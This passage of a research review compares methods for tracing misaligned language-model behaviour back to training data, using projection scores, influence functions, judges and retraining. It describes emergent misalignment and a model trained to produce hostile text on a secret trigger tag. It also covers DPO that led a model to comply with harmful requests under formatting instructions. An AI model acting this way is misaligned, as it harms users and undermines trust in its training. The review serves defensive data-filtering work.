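Bad medical advice resembles the evil answers that define the CAV, because both recommend harming someone. A wrong solution to a problem about selling hair clips lacks this resemblance, so its activation may lie no further along the "evil" direction than a correct solution's, even if training on it makes the model worse. A gradient can still reveal this effect because it measures how a training step on the example would change the model's parameters, which also affect its answers about revenge.

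Projection difference is a partial remedy. Suppose wrong solutions have projection scores 0.1 higher on average than correct ones, while differences in topic and wording between problems give the scores a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, a random wrong solution scores higher than a random correct one only 53% of the time. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer to the same problem removes much of the variation. If this reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the figure rises to 76%. Projection difference worked better than the vector filter on the mathematics data, though Kowal and colleagues found it less reliable there than the gradient methods.

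They therefore recommend projection when the training data resembles the situations where the behaviour appears, and gradients when it doesn't. This makes sense, but the evidence for the gradient recommendation comes largely from one dataset. The analyst also may not know in advance which case applies, since emergent misalignment is surprising because the data and the behaviour seem unrelated.

### Removing groups of examples

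A ranked list shows which examples scored highest, but not what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore also tested their groups based on sparse-autoencoder features, each containing the examples that activated a feature above a threshold. They added up the influence of the examples in each group, removed whole groups in order of influence until a target share of the data was gone, and retrained Qwen on the rest.

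On the extreme-opinions data, the evil score changed more when the researchers removed groups ranked by Concept Influence than when they removed groups ranked by ordinary influence functions. This was true for both the top and the bottom groups, and the difference was largest when they removed 25–80% of the data. The top 20% of groups by Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions.

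Groups this large are better for describing a dataset than for cleaning it, since removing them also removes many harmless examples. The autoencoder was trained on a Gemma model rather than Qwen, so its features describe topics in the text, which Qwen may represent differently.

### A dataset of real conversations

The test closest to ordinary use involved OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. They chose the older model because Qwen2.5 was already good at following instructions before fine-tuning. They ranked the data by its estimated contribution to "evil" and trained on the lowest-scoring part. MTBench measures how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

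| Training data | Evil score | MTBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of OASST1 | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter, the simplest of the four methods, did best overall. It kept the whole gain in instruction-following and prevented 1.5 points of the 1.8-point increase in evil.

But 1.8 points on a scale of 100 is a small effect. An average of 2.3 could mean that a few answers were extremely evil or that many were slightly objectionable, which are very different safety problems. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the benefit probably came from using only 5% of it. Picking the best of many combinations of method and data size also makes the result look better than it would on a fresh evaluation.

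In all of these experiments, the way the judge scores evil also affects which ranking looks best. The gradient methods used those scores to choose their target answers from the evaluation itself. This overlap probably matters little, since Paulo and colleagues got similar rankings when they computed influence from only half of their evaluation questions. The models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change them, so the results may not carry over to full training of a much larger model.

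### Filtering preference data

Goodfire tested a projection method on a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The model, OLMo 2 7B, had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused, unless the request contained a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". With that instruction, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

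The researchers found 150 requests that showed this pattern. For each, they subtracted the activation for the earlier model's answer from the activation for the later model's answer, and the average difference became the CAV. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity between this CAV and

$$h(x, y_{\text{accepted}}) - h(x, y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

This score is the projection difference computed with the rejected answer instead of the model's own, divided by the length of the difference. It suits DPO better than ordinary fine-tuning because DPO explicitly trains the model to prefer one answer over the other. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

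Removing the 30,000 pairs that projection ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Removing pairs chosen by an LLM judge or a gradient method reduced it less. The projection ranking cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. Scores for mathematics and instruction-following barely changed, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the same pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. When the researchers removed the fewest pairs, the judge and the gradient method both did better than projection.

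This is the strongest evidence for projection on realistic data. It is also a favourable case, because the training pairs contain the behaviour being traced, compliance with harmful requests. Since the CAV came from comparing the model before and after DPO, the method could diagnose the problem after training but not screen the data beforehand.

### Reading the text instead

A text classifier or a language model can find harmful examples without using activations if the examples look harmful. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. All their examples were bad career advice, so separating good examples from bad ones could not help. They averaged the results over 12 training runs.

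| 20% of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So some bad examples matter more than others, and a harmfulness score captures only part of the difference. The most influential advice was often absurdly wrong, such as telling someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential advice included recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But filtering by a language model's ratings of wrongness, overconfidence and similar properties changed the misalignment rate less than filtering by influence.

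Some of the less influential examples may teach the model less in general. Training on only the least influential 20% also reduced the rate of bad answers about careers themselves, from about 95% to just under 80%.

In a second experiment, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC influence scores), yet filtering by EK-FAC changed misalignment slightly more than filtering by WildGuard. A method's accuracy at labelling bad examples is therefore a poor substitute for testing the method by retraining, though it is much easier to measure.

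Influence scores from one model also worked less well on another. Rank correlations between models were mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice, compared with 0.75–0.85 between training runs of the same model. Computing influence scores on the model that will be trained is therefore better, and the same may be true of projection scores.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested projection, which Paulo and colleagues did not, and compared it with both a judge and EK-FAC. Its experiment fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the data by each method and retrained.

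| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Projection score | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Filtering by projection score (a centred vector filter with a filter-CAV) left 1,417 bad examples in the data but removed most of the misalignment. Filtering with EK-FAC left only 334 more bad examples, but the retrained model's misalignment rate was over four times as high. With 800 answers per model, the misalignment rates after EK-FAC filtering and random removal differ by only about one standard error, so EK-FAC may not have helped at all.

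This conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' results, possibly because they contrasted good and bad answers when computing influence. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that attributing unsafe answers directly to training data is often ineffective.

The judge's perfect result is a serious challenge to projection for openly harmful data. An analyst who can describe the unwanted behaviour should include a judge in the comparison, at least on a sample. The case for projection is stronger when the dataset is too large for a judge to read or the relevant property is hard to describe.

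### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

The same researchers then tried to remove seven behaviours that ordinary assistant training had strengthened in OLMo 3 7B. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained on 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For most behaviours, no method beat random removal. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal of harmful requests, where projection and the judge worked best.

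Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so the top 10% should easily have included them. But after the top 10% was removed, the model used the phrase as often as before. Removing the bold markers from the training examples didn't reduce bold text either.

The likely reason is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours. Its earlier training included instruction-following data, and fine-tuning may mainly have made it act as an assistant more consistently, which also brought out the other behaviours. Training only on coding problems also produced most of them, including the liberal lean, which supports this explanation. Refusal, again the exception, didn't increase after training on code, but it did when the researchers added the examples that projection or the judge had ranked highest for refusal.

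These experiments used a short LoRA run, and the resulting model gave usable assistant answers only about half the time, so the behaviour scores are noisy. The results still suggest checking, before any attribution, whether training on an unrelated part of the dataset also produces the behaviour. If it does, there may be no small set of responsible examples for projection or any other method to find.

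### Tests that don't retrain

Some studies only check whether the top-ranked examples contain the concept. Kowal and colleagues did this with a 33-million-parameter model they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a secret tag. They looked for features that had appeared only after this training and ranked the data by Concept Influence on those features. The ranking had an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance, and finding the features did not require knowing the tag. However, the hostile examples were easy to recognise and made up half of the data.

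*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai et al., 2025) applies concept-level attribution to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. If such a model draws Pikachu in pencil, ordinary attribution tends to find other pencil drawings, but the character's owner wants to know which training images the model learned Pikachu from.

At each step, the model predicts the noise $\epsilon(x_t; c)$ in the unfinished image $x_t$, given a prompt $c$. Let $c_-$ be the prompt without the concept, here "pencil drawing". The direction of the concept is then

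$$\delta = \epsilon(x_t; c) - \epsilon(x_t; c_-).$$

Concept-TRAK uses a loss that falls as the model's prediction moves along $\delta$ from its current value. The gradient of this loss is proportional to $-\nabla_\theta(\delta \cdot \epsilon)$, with $\delta$ held fixed. The method is therefore close to Concept Influence, but uses the predicted noise in place of a layer's activation. Each training picture has a second loss, and lowering it moves the model's output towards that picture. The score combines the gradients of the two losses through the inverse Hessian, as in an ordinary influence function.

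Park and colleagues tested this on coloured shapes and on photographs of faces. They left one combination, such as red triangles, out of each training set, then had the model generate it. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked training images that contained the concept. The other three methods attribute the whole image.

| Generated image | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
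| Shapes, familiar combination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shapes, new combination | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faces, familiar combination | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Faces, new combination | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK always found triangles and never red shapes. Concept-TRAK could search for colour and shape separately, which explains its advantage on new combinations.

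The AbC benchmark tests whether a method can find the few pictures that defined a new concept among 100,000 others. In a test on 48 generated images, Concept-TRAK found 95.5% of the defining pictures in its top ten, compared with 4% for TRAK. The largest single gain, from 56.4% to 95.5%, came from scaling the gradients at every step to the same length, which doesn't require a concept target. Averaging over 256 generated images nearly eliminated the advantage, with 91% for Concept-TRAK and about 89% for DAS and D-TRAK.

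Park and colleagues give two reasons for not retraining. A concept such as eyeglasses can remain common in the data even after half of it is removed, so the model would still learn it. Retraining dozens of image generators would also take too much computing time. Both reasons are fair, but the shapes test can't establish which pictures the generator learned from, because a simple triangle detector would get a perfect score without using the generator.
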